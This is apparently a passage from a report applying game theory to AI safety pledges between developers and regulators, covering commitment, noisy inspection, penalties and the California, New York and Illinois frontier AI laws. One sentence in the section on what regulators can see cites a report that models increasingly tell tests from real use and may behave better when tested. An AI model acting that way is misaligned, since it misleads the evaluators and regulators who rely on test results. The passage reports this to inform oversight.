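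Schelling also recommends dividing a bargain into small steps. Two people may each be willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but hold back for fear of being cheated. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. A developer and a regulator could similarly trade one safety measure for one exemption at a time, although whoever moves last can still cheat on the final step.

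Each side must also be able to tell whether the other has kept its word. In 1950 the US agency running Marshall Plan aid to Europe announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it hadn't settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling says this made the plan implausible. A regulator that promises "lighter rules" has the same difficulty unless both sides know what the rules would have been. In the running example, r = 0 is easy to recognize.

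### When both sides can commit

If the developer and the regulator simultaneously bind themselves to one number each, the result is again s = 2 and r = 4, because choosing a number to be bound to is the same decision as choosing the number.

In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) studies games in which players can pledge to rule out some of their own options before they play. In some games, such pledges lead to better results for the players than any they could reach without commitment, as *Bilateral commitment* (2009) shows. But Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that such unconditional pledges cannot lead the players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas conditional ones can. In that game, each of the two players does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither was.

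*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) provides the general theory of conditional commitments. In its example, two divorcing spouses may each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. A spouse who hires a flexible lawyer never does worse than with any other choice, so both can hire one and settle amicably. Neither has to trust the other, because a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer immediately faces an aggressive opponent.

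Conditions can also contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. The same problem would arise if a developer pledged to do one unit more than the rules required and the regulator pledged to require one unit more than the developer did. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the wording of the other side's commitment instead of on the resulting action. Each commitment must also specify a definite action for every wording the other side might use.

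They prove that in any two-player game with finitely many strategies, suitable voluntary conditional commitments can support almost any outcome, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the other were trying to keep its payoff as low as possible. They say that the result extends easily to games with infinitely many strategies. In the running example, the regulator can always keep its loss to 25 by setting r = 5, however little the developer does, and the developer's threat pushed it exactly to that limit.

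The theorem is less helpful for predicting what a real developer and regulator would do, because it allows every bargain from 2.93 to 7.1 and doesn't determine which one they would reach. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that so many possible outcomes call for a lot of coordination, and suggest that the parties talk first and then sign the same contract. Zhu and colleagues build a similar procedure for artificial agents, in which each agent proposes its own action and the proposals are binding only if every agent accepts the joint plan.

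*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) shows that two sides free to make any commitments they like can do worse than if they could make none. In the model, an adviser knows the facts and a decision-maker chooses what to do. Beforehand, each can promise to pay the other, or to destroy some of its own money, depending on the facts and the decision. One example has two equally likely situations, L and R. Each cell gives the adviser's payoff and then the decision-maker's.

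| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation L** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Situation R** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

The adviser wants action 0 in both situations, so its advice is worthless. The decision-maker always takes action 0, which is better for it on average. Their combined payoff averages 6.

Now suppose the adviser promises to burn 5, and the decision-maker promises to burn 12, if the decision-maker takes action 0 in situation R. The adviser no longer wants action 0 in R, so the decision-maker can trust its advice and takes action 1 there. Nobody burns anything, but the average combined payoff falls from 6 to 5. The decision-maker's average rises from 2 to 3, while the adviser's falls from 4 to 2.

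The adviser can't avoid this outcome by withdrawing its promise if the decision-maker then stops listening to it. Without advice, the decision-maker would get an average of −4 from action 0, because of its own promise to burn 12, and 1 from action 1. The adviser would therefore have to pay it an average of 5 to choose action 0, but action 0 is worth only 4 to the adviser.

The order of commitments also matters. If the adviser commits first and the decision-maker can respond, Geffner proves that the total is never lower than the best fixed action would give, which is 6 in the example. If the decision-maker commits first, the best total is always possible, but the result may also be worse than before. A developer that knows its model better than the regulator does is somewhat like the adviser, though the comparison is loose because Geffner's players promise money and somebody later verifies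 the facts. Still, the example shows that letting both sides bind themselves doesn't guarantee a better result.

### If-then frameworks

Many actual safety pledges depend on what a model can do, not on what the regulator does. In an if-then framework, a developer says that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the developer will add certain protections or hold the model back until they are ready.

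Suppose a framework requires an effort of 4 if tests find that a model could help someone build a weapon, and an effort of 2 if they don't. Once the tests are finished, the effort is the same whether the regulator sets r at 0 or at 8, so the regulator's best reply is the usual (10 − s)/2. If the framework is binding and the regulator knows the test results, it works like the unconditional pledges of the previous section. The developer can use it to bring about the leader outcome, but not to get an exemption from the rules.

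Frameworks of this general type are now common. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a document in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. A developer could add a clause that made its safeguards depend on how governments treated it. That clause would be a promise or a threat even if the rest of the framework were not. A clause that depended on rivals' actions would also be conditional, but it would be aimed at them rather than at governments.

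## When the regulator sees the choice imperfectly

A regulator that sees the developer's effort exactly doesn't need a pledge, but inspectors make mistakes. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the developer then loses everything it gains by leading, however rare the mistakes are. On this argument, an inspector whose report is right 99 times in 100 wipes out the whole gain rather than about a hundredth of it.

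### Bagwell's game

In Bagwell's example, a leader acts and a follower replies. Turocy (2016) gives the payoffs in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, with the leader's payoff first in each cell. The action names here are descriptive.

| | Soft reply | Tough reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed action** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Usual action** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each player gains or loses exactly as much by switching actions as in the game between Row and Column, so the strategic problem is the same. The usual action is dominant for the leader, and the follower does best to answer the committed action softly and the usual action toughly. If they choose simultaneously, the leader takes the usual action, the follower acts toughly, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, the leader takes the committed action, the follower replies softly, and the leader gets 5.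 The follower's payoff falls from 4 to 2, so it has more reason than Column to resent being led.

Now suppose the follower sees only a report that is wrong 1% of the time, and we look for an equilibrium in pure strategies, where each player chooses without randomizing.

Suppose first that the leader is certain to take the committed action and the follower knows this. A report of the usual action must then be a mistake, so the follower should reply softly to it. Replying toughly to such reports would lower its average from 2 points to 1.99. But if the follower replies softly to every report, the leader can switch to the usual action and get 6 points instead of 5, so this can't be an equilibrium.

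Suppose instead that the leader is certain to take the usual action. The follower then gives the tough reply to every report, and the leader gets 4 from the usual action but would get only 3 from the committed one. Neither player gains by switching, so the simultaneous outcome is the only equilibrium in pure strategies.

That hundredth of a point accounts for the difference from perfect observation. A follower that sees perfectly loses nothing by planning a tough reply to the usual action, because the plan deters the leader and the follower never has to carry it out. With a 1% error rate, the follower sometimes has to carry it out against a leader that it knows has done nothing wrong. The follower would rather not, and the leader can work this out. Because the follower believes it already knows what the leader did, it ignores a report that is right 99% of the time.

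### A leader that cheats one time in a hundred

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed odds. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader outcome when the noise is small.

Suppose the leader takes the committed action 99% of the time. In 10,000 plays, it takes the usual action 100 times, and the follower gets a correct report in 99 of them. In the other 9,900 plays, the follower gets a false report of the usual action 99 times. A report of the usual action is therefore as likely to be false as true. A wrong reply loses the follower one point in either case, so it is indifferent between the two replies and willing to choose at random.

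Suppose the regulator replies softly to 49% of these bad reports and to every report of the committed action. The leader then gets a soft reply 99.5% of the time if it takes the committed action and 49.5% of the time if it takes the usual one. It averages 4.99 points either way, so it is willing to choose at random too. Neither player can gain by changing its odds, so this is an equilibrium, and the leader gets only 0.01 of a point less than it would under perfect observation.

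Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give the general formula for a game with the same structure. If reports are wrong with probability e, the leader takes the committed action with probability 1 − e, and the follower replies softly to a bad report with probability (1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e). In Bagwell's game this gives:

| Error rate | Leader takes the committed action | Leader's average points |
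|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 1% | 99% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 4.88 |
| 20% | 80% | 4.67 |
| 30% | 0% | 4.00 |

The last row differs because, as the error rate rises, the follower has to reply toughly to a larger share of the bad reports to deter the leader. At 25% it replies toughly to all of them and can do no more. Turocy, who used software to find every equilibrium, likewise found that an equilibrium with a high chance of commitment exists only if reports are right at least three-quarters of the time. He also found a third equilibrium at 1% noise, in which the leader rarely takes the committed action and gets about 4.01 points, hardly more than in the simultaneous outcome.

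### Which outcome to expect

The simultaneous outcome is obviously stable, since each player would lose by departing from it. In the mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between two actions yet must choose between them with exactly the right odds. Van Damme and Hurkens nevertheless favour the mixed equilibrium, based on a theory of how rational players would select among several equilibria. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that games with more players also have at least one outcome of the noise-free game that approximately survives small noise, barring special coincidences in the payoffs.

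Players may also learn by trial and error. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, used the same payoffs as in the game between Row and Column to study populations that gradually shift towards strategies that have had the highest payoffs. Most of their learning processes can end at the simultaneous outcome. In finite populations, this is the long-run result if the population is larger than one divided by the error rate, which means more than 100 players at a 1% error rate. Only one process always led to the leader outcome, and they considered its assumptions about what players know somewhat unrealistic.

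Another objection to Bagwell is that his follower is unrealistically certain about the leader. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that commitment loses its value only if the follower has nothing to learn from observing the leader's choice. In practice, the follower nearly always has some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, and so can learn something from a report of that choice.

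Oechssler and Schlag cite a result by Adolph that commitment regains its value if players also make mistakes in carrying out their plans. Suppose the leader intends to keep the commitment but slips 2% of the time, while reports are wrong 1% of the time. A report that the leader broke the commitment is then true about two times in three, so the follower should respond toughly to it, which gives the leader a reason to try to avoid such reports. An inspector can therefore keep a developer careful if the inspector makes fewer mistakes than the developer.

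### Laboratory experiments

Huck and Müller tested the question on students at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. The leader earned 4.80 German marks in the leader outcome and 3.20 in the simultaneous outcome. In the noisy versions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope and then drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The chip's number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the other one on the outside of the envelope. The follower replied before opening it. Nobody met the same opponent twice, so a leader couldn't build a reputation with any one follower.

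| Reports right | Rounds | Leaders committing, first round | Leaders committing, last round | Leader outcome, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% |
| 99% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% |
| 90% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% |
| 90% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% |

With 10% noise, most leaders started with the usual action, as Bagwell would predict, but moved away from it with experience. Followers mostly took the reports at face value. When the report showed the committed action, they gave a tough reply in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders noticed this and committed more often. The slightly better result with 1% noise than with none is probably a quirk, since Huck and Müller thought that students in the simplest version had become bored and were switching for variety. In a follow-up note, *The quality of the signal matters*, Müller found that the results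 were due to the quality of the signal and not to players' knowledge of who had physically moved first.

The leader's advantage is smaller when players have more options. In *Noisy leadership*, Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006) had pairs of firms choose how much to produce, and the follower saw either the leader's exact quantity or nothing. Leaders did better when followers were more likely to see their choice, but the effect was weak and their advantage was smaller than theory predicts. Followers who saw a leader exploit its position tended to produce a little more than was best for them, apparently to punish the leader, so leaders held back. Followers who saw nothing tried to guess the leader's quantity and respond to it.

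Hildenbrand (2010), in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*, notes that each player had 20 options in this experiment and only two in Huck and Müller's. The results largely matched those of other quantity experiments, including ones in which followers saw the leader's choice without noise. So something other than noise may have held the leaders back.

Followers' resentment might explain this. In one of the quantity games that Hildenbrand surveys, leading should raise the leader's profit from 64 to 72 and cut the follower's from 64 to 36, and leaders mostly produced less than predicted. In a game where firms chose prices, leading should raise the leader's profit from 53 to 58 and the follower's from 53 to 68, and typical prices in the last rounds matched the prediction. The running example is more like the price game. The regulator's loss falls from 16 to 9 when the developer leads, so the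 regulator has little reason to punish the developer for leading.

In the experiments, Bagwell's result poorly predicts the behavior of experienced players with two options and a fairly accurate report. The experiments provide less evidence about a regulator that makes one large decision every few years and has few chances to learn.

### A fallible inspector in the running example

Now suppose the inspector reports the developer's effort with some error, and the regulator is certain that the effort is 4. If the inspector reports 3, the regulator attributes the difference to error and still sets r = 3. It would do the same after any other report, so the developer can treat intervention as fixed and cut its effort to 2. An effort of 2 is the only level the regulator can be certain of without giving the developer a reason to change it. In pure strategies, the result is therefore again s = 2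 and r = 4, and the developer's loss is 14.

This reasoning holds only if every level of effort could produce any report. If the inspector is never off by more than half a unit, a report of 2 proves that the effort wasn't 4, and the regulator can't attribute the low report to inspector error. A crude check that never misses a large shortfall may therefore do more to keep a developer from cutting its effort than a check that is usually precise but occasionally far off.

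An equilibrium like the mixed one also exists here if the developer can choose only 2 or 4 and the inspector confuses them 1% of the time. The developer chooses 4 about 99% of the time. The regulator sets r at about 3 after a good report and 3.5 after a bad one, and the developer's loss is 12.02, almost as low as with perfect observation. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if the developer could also choose 3, and the regulator assumed that a report of 3 was an error, the developer would choose 3 and cut its loss to about 10.5.

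The regulator's doubt about the developer helps more. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies a leader that has private information about itself and a follower that sees the leader's action with noise. In the running example, the regulator might not know how much the developer benefits from its own safety work. The benefit might average 2 per unit of effort but be higher for some developers and lower for others. Developers with a higher benefit do more safety work, so the regulator can learn something from the report.

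How much weight the regulator should give the report depends on how much of the variation in reports comes from real differences between developers. Call that share w, and assume that both the differences and the errors follow bell curves. If w is one half, a report one unit above average should raise the regulator's estimate of effort by half a unit. In general, one more unit of effort raises the estimate by w on average and lowers intervention by w/2, which saves the developer 2w. A developer with the average benefit therefore chooses:

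s = 2 + 2w

| Share of variation that is real (w) | Effort | Average intervention | Developer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 12.02 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The regulator knows that developers work harder to improve their reports and allows for that, so it isn't fooled. A little noise now does only a little damage, and Bagwell's sudden collapse occurs only when the regulator is certain what kind of developer it is dealing with. The formula also implies that if the regulator becomes surer of this while its inspections stay as noisy as before, w falls and the developer makes less effort.

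### When looking costs something

A regulator may be able to see the effort exactly, but only by paying for staff time or specialist testers. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer credit the basic result to Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*. If the follower must pay to see the leader's action, the leader's advantage disappears in every pure-strategy equilibrium, even if the cost is tiny. A follower that is certain what it would find won't pay to look, which is much the same reason as in Bagwell's game.

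Mixed strategies don't avoid this problem in the running example. Suppose the regulator inspects with probability q. An extra unit of effort lowers intervention by half a unit if the regulator inspects and has no effect otherwise, so the developer chooses s = 2 + 2q. Because the developer doesn't randomize, the regulator can calculate its effort without inspecting. The regulator therefore saves its money, q falls to zero, and the result is s = 2 and r = 4. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games a small observation cost leaves both players with the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't observe the leader's choice at all. They also find that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational.

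Enough uncertainty about the developer also solves this problem. Say half of all developers get a benefit of 1 from each unit of effort and half get a benefit of 3. Without inspections, their efforts are 1 and 3. A regulator that didn't know which kind it faced would set r = 4 and have an average loss of 16.5. Knowing the effort would cut this to 16.25, so an inspection is worth up to 0.25 to the regulator. Once developers expect inspections, they raise their efforts to 3 and 5. The regulator still doesn't know which it will find, so it keeps inspecting. The leader's advantage therefore survives as long as the inspection cost is below 0.25.

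The regulator would gain far more from inspections than it is willing to pay for them. In the original example, where the regulator has no doubts about the developer, guaranteed inspections would cut the regulator's loss from 16 to 9. If each inspection cost 1, its total loss would be 10. But when the time came to inspect, it would expect an effort of 4 and see no point in checking. It would do better if a law obliged it to inspect, or if someone else paid. Even a guaranteed one-in-two chance of an inspection would raise the developer's effort to 3.

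A guaranteed chance of being seen works less smoothly in some other games. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a game with two options for each player, in which the follower sees the leader's action with a fixed probability and otherwise sees nothing. The leader plays as though unseen if that probability is two-thirds or less, and as though certain to be seen if it is three-quarters or more. Between those values, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The effect of a few more inspections might therefore range from none to large, depending on the industry.

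### A pledge in place of an inspection

A binding pledge of 4 works here as it did when the regulator couldn't yet see the effort, so the regulator can set r = 3 without an inspector. The pledge lowers the developer's loss by 2 when the regulator learns nothing from inspections, by 0.5 when half the variation in reports is real, and by almost nothing when the reports are nearly perfect.

The regulator still has to observe the pledge and whatever makes it binding, and Bagwell's argument applies to these as well. If the regulator might misread the pledge, and is certain beforehand what it will contain, it should ignore what it reads. But a specific, published pledge is much easier to interpret correctly than a year of safety work. A pledge to run "appropriate" tests brings the noise back, because the developer and the regulator may disagree about what it requires.

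Someone also has to be able to discover a breach. This requirement is lighter than it may seem, because an auditor, a court or a former employee can discover the breach long after the regulator has set its rules, and a large enough penalty can make up for a modest chance of detection. An inspection meant to inform the rules, by contrast, has to be accurate and has to be finished before the regulator writes them.

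### What regulators can see of frontier developers

Under current law, regulators see much more of what developers write about their safety work than of the work itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But they may black out trade secrets and security details, and the Act doesn't provide for state inspectors to watch the tests.

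European regulators can see more. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. The EU's AI Act also allows the European Commission to demand documents and evaluate models, with access to source code if necessary. These powers are closer to those of the inspector in the running example, but a power to inspect has little effect on a developer that doesn't expect the regulator to use it.

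Direct testing also produces errors. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result can be weak evidence of how it will behave with customers. A test of the finished model also measures the risk that remains, so the regulator still has to guess how much effort the developer made to reduce that risk and how much of that effort will continue.

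Much of what regulators receive also differs from the noisy reports in Bagwell's game, because the developer writes it. An inspector who misreads one result in a hundred is as likely to err in the developer's favour as against it, but a developer choosing what to put in a summary has an interest in what the regulator concludes. The California Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes the summaries more believable. But the regulator then relies on the developer's fear of punishment, as it would with a binding pledge.

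Regulators can most easily check whether a document exists, whether a named test took place and how a released model responds to their own questions. They have more trouble finding out how hard a company's testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, whether managers overruled a warning, how well the company guards its models against theft, or whether it still monitors customers six months after release. A pledge about these less visible matters can add more than a pledge to publish another report.

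## What makes a pledge binding

A regulator can rely on a pledge about work it can't watch only if the developer would lose by breaking the pledge. How large that loss must be depends on how much the developer promised.

### How large the penalty must be

Once the regulator has set its rules, the burden of regulation, 4r, no longer depends on what the developer does. The rest of the developer's loss is ½s² − 2s, which is lowest at s = 2, where it equals −2. A developer that keeps a pledge of s instead of dropping to 2 therefore gives up:

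(½s² − 2s) − (−2) = ½(s − 2)²

The pledge holds only if the expected penalty is at least this large. The expected penalty is the chance that someone detects and punishes a breach, times the size of the penalty. For a pledge of 4, the expected penalty must be at least 2. A penalty of 2 is enough if punishment is certain, but the penalty must be at least 8 if the chance is one in four, and at least 200 if it is one in a hundred.

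But a company can't lose more than it has. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Thomas argues that AI companies will discount the damages from lawsuits after a catastrophe because they know they couldn't pay them.

Mistakes also limit how far penalties can rise. Suppose an enforcer punishes 25% of developers that break a pledge of 4, but also 5% of those that keep it. Breaking the pledge raises the chance of punishment by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty must be 10 to deter a breach. An honest developer then expects to lose 0.5 to mistaken punishment, a quarter of the 2 it gained by pledging. If the enforcer catches only 10% of breaches and still punishes 5% of developers that keep the pledge, the penalty must be 40. The honest developer then expects to lose 2, which cancels its gain from pledging.

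### What weak enforcement still buys

An expected penalty too small to support a pledge of 4 may still support a smaller one. The table gives the strongest pledge that each expected penalty can support.

| Expected penalty | Strongest pledge that holds | Intervention (r) | Developer's loss | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.125 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 13.13 | 14.06 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 12.25 |
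| 1.125 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 12.13 | 10.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 |

An expected penalty of 0.5 is only a quarter of what a pledge of 4 requires, but it gives the developer three-quarters of its possible gain and the regulator a little over half of its own. The developer loses almost nothing by raising its effort slightly above 2, so a small penalty is enough to keep it there.

Pledging too much is worse for the developer than pledging nothing. Suppose it pledges 4 when the expected penalty for breaking the pledge is only 0.5. The regulator can work out that the developer will drop to 2, so it sets r = 4. The developer does drop to 2 and loses 14.5, including the expected penalty. It would have lost 12.5 by pledging 3 and 14 by pledging nothing.

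These figures assume that every breach carries the same penalty. If the penalty depends on how serious the breach is, as it does in the American laws described below, small breaches become tempting. For example, if the expected penalty is 2 for dropping from 4 to 2 and 1 for dropping from 4 to 3, the developer drops to 3, because that saves it 1.5, more than the penalty of 1. To hold the developer at 4, the expected penalty has to rise by 2 for each unit of missing effort, reaching 4 for the full breach.

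### How a pledge comes undone

A developer can avoid the penalty for breaking a pledge by rewriting the pledge first. Whether this does any harm depends on how quickly the regulator can respond. If the regulator can raise r from 3 to 4 as soon as the developer cuts its effort to 2, rewriting raises the developer's loss from 12 to 14, so the developer will keep the pledge as it is. But if changing the rules takes three years and rewriting the pledge takes an afternoon, the developer's loss falls to 10 in the meantime. A regulator that expects this will set r = 4 at the start. Thomas reports a real case of rewriting from 2026, when Anthropic dropped a central guarantee about new models, citing competitors that were "blazing ahead."

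Vague wording weakens a pledge in a similar way, even if the developer never rewrites it. Suppose a developer pledges "appropriate" effort and means an effort level of 4, but a court would accept anything from 2.5 upwards. The pledge then holds the developer to 2.5 at most, however large the penalty.

The person who can enforce the pledge may also prefer not to. In the running example, the regulator has good reason to enforce it while the effort is still to come. Releasing the developer from a pledge of 4 would leave the developer better off by 2 and the regulator worse off by 8, so the developer couldn't pay the regulator enough to agree. An investor who shares the developer's profits would be a much worse enforcer, because both would profit from a breach.

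After the breach, the regulator's loss is 17 whether or not it punishes the developer, and a lawsuit costs money. A plan to punish may therefore not be what economists call time-consistent, because the regulator may no longer want to carry it out when the time comes. This is less of a problem for an enforcer that deals with many companies, since letting one off would encourage the others to break their pledges. A second enforcer also helps. Thomas proposes an industry body with legal powers over its members, and suggests that a government agency could sue if the body did nothing.

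### Devices that could bind a developer

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability. Someone must be able to see what the developer does, make the developer explain itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. The available devices for binding a pledge differ mostly in who has these powers.

| Device | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs | Who can release the developer |
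|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers, staff, investors, regulators | Trust and future business | Anyone who chooses to overlook the breach |
| Contract | The other party | Damages, or a lost deal | The other party |
| Charter or trust | Directors, trustees, some shareholders | Managers' jobs, or a court order | Usually the shareholders, by vote |
| Outside auditor | Nobody directly, since auditors only report | A bad report | The developer, unless a law requires the audit |
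| Law on deceptive statements | Mainly public authorities | Orders and fines | The authority, by not acting |
| Law on the developer's own framework | A state's attorney general | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat in two states | The developer, by rewriting; the attorney general, by not suing |

**Reputation** alone can make a pledge binding if the developer cares enough about the future. Suppose the developer and the regulator play the same game every few years, and the regulator never believes the developer again after catching it breaking a pledge. Breaking a pledge of 4 gains the developer 2 now but raises its loss from 12 to 14 in every later round. The pledge holds if the developer cares at least half as much about each round as about the one before. If the regulator discovers only one breach in four, the developer must care at least four-fifths as much. A company that thinks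 the next two years will decide whether it survives probably doesn't care that much about later rounds.

Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI and calls the leading developers' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost includes these commitments because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. The ratings are one person's judgment. The American laws discussed below now give some of the commitments legal force.

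**Contracts** work best when a breach would hurt the other party. A customer who has a contract for a carefully tested model may be glad to skip the tests and get the model early. An insurer has more reason to enforce the contract because it pays for accidents. But Thomas points out that the pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States provides policies of only $500 million, less than the insurance on a single airliner, and that the government covers a further tier. After decades of failure, insurers against computer crime did get their customers to take more care, mostly by insisting on old precautions such as installing software updates promptly. An AI insurer might also hold a developer to basic precautions, but it would find it harder to judge whether the developer had looked hard enough for a new kind of danger.

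**A charter or trust** can put safety decisions in the hands of people who gain less from breaking the pledge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and a separate trust can choose a majority of its board. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the law of Delaware, where many public benefit corporations register, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose. A charter also determines who makes safety decisions but not how much safety work the company does, so a regulator would still have to guess what the directors will choose.

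**Outside auditors** mainly raise the chance of detection. If the penalty for a breach is 4 and the chance of punishment is one in eight, the strongest credible pledge is 3. An auditor who raises that chance to one in two makes a pledge of 4 credible at the same penalty. Most of this benefit disappears if the developer can choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.

**Laws on deceptive statements** punish lies, but breaking a promise isn't necessarily a lie. A developer that sincerely pledged an effort of 4 in March and changed its mind in July may not have deceived anyone, unlike one that claims an effort of 4 after making an effort of 2. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but private citizens can't sue under the same law. Such laws still help make a pledge binding, because a developer that secretly breaks its pledge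 will eventually have to answer questions about it. It must then either admit the breach or lie and risk a further penalty.

### Laws that enforce a developer's own framework

Three American states have passed laws that make a developer's published safety framework legally binding. The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act. Illinois became the third when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

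The laws share much of their wording. Each applies mainly to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The laws define these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. A company can face a fine if it "fails to comply with its own" framework. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the text of the California law in *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws.

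| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the framework begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Largest fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
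| Time to publish a change and the reasons for it | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

These laws require a company to make a pledge, but they don't set a level of safety effort. The company chooses what to promise, much like the developer in the running example that could pick its own floor. If it expects lighter regulation in return, it has a reason to promise more safety effort than it would otherwise make. If it doesn't, each specific promise only adds to what it can be fined for. Its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less, so a law that punishes broken promises could make the promises vaguer.

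The wording of the laws allows an empty framework. California and Illinois require a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of outside testers and the protection of its models against theft. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" them, which may make an empty framework harder to defend. All three laws ban misleading statements, including those about compliance with the framework, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

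The laws also let a company weaken its framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so the public may first hear of the change after it has been made. A company that wants people to believe its framework might address this by promising six months' notice before weakening anything, since the laws already require the framework to cover how it will be updated. On a plain reading, cutting safety work without that notice would then breach the framework, and the attorney general could sue.

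Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so an attorney general who isn't interested can leave a breach unpunished. The federal government can also release developers from their obligations. California's law doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. Federal intervention is a realistic possibility. The National Law Review notes that President Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws only days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

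Employees may be the most likely to discover a breach. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also give these staff a way to report violations anonymously inside the company.

Illinois adds an independent auditor. An earlier version of California's bill had a section on independent audits, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but the final law doesn't. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes and any other material it reasonably needs. Its report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material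 departures from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the report and a redacted copy.

The company still picks and pays its auditor, and the auditor checks whether the company kept its own promises, so a company with a weak framework can get a perfect report. But if the framework makes specific commitments, the audit could be the most valuable part of the law, because it gives an outsider regular access to work that the state would otherwise know only from the company's summaries.

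As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine under California's law. New York's and Illinois's duties to follow a framework had not yet begun, so nobody could have broken them.

### The fines beside the revenue

California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to a State Assembly committee. New York made the same cut for first violations and reduced the maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the running example, if the old maximum had been just enough to hold a pledge of 4, a penalty one-tenth as large would hold a pledge of about 2.6.

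| Largest fine | Share of revenue at $500 million a year | Share of revenue at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (all three states, first violation) | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| 3% of worldwide turnover (European Union) | 3% | 3% |

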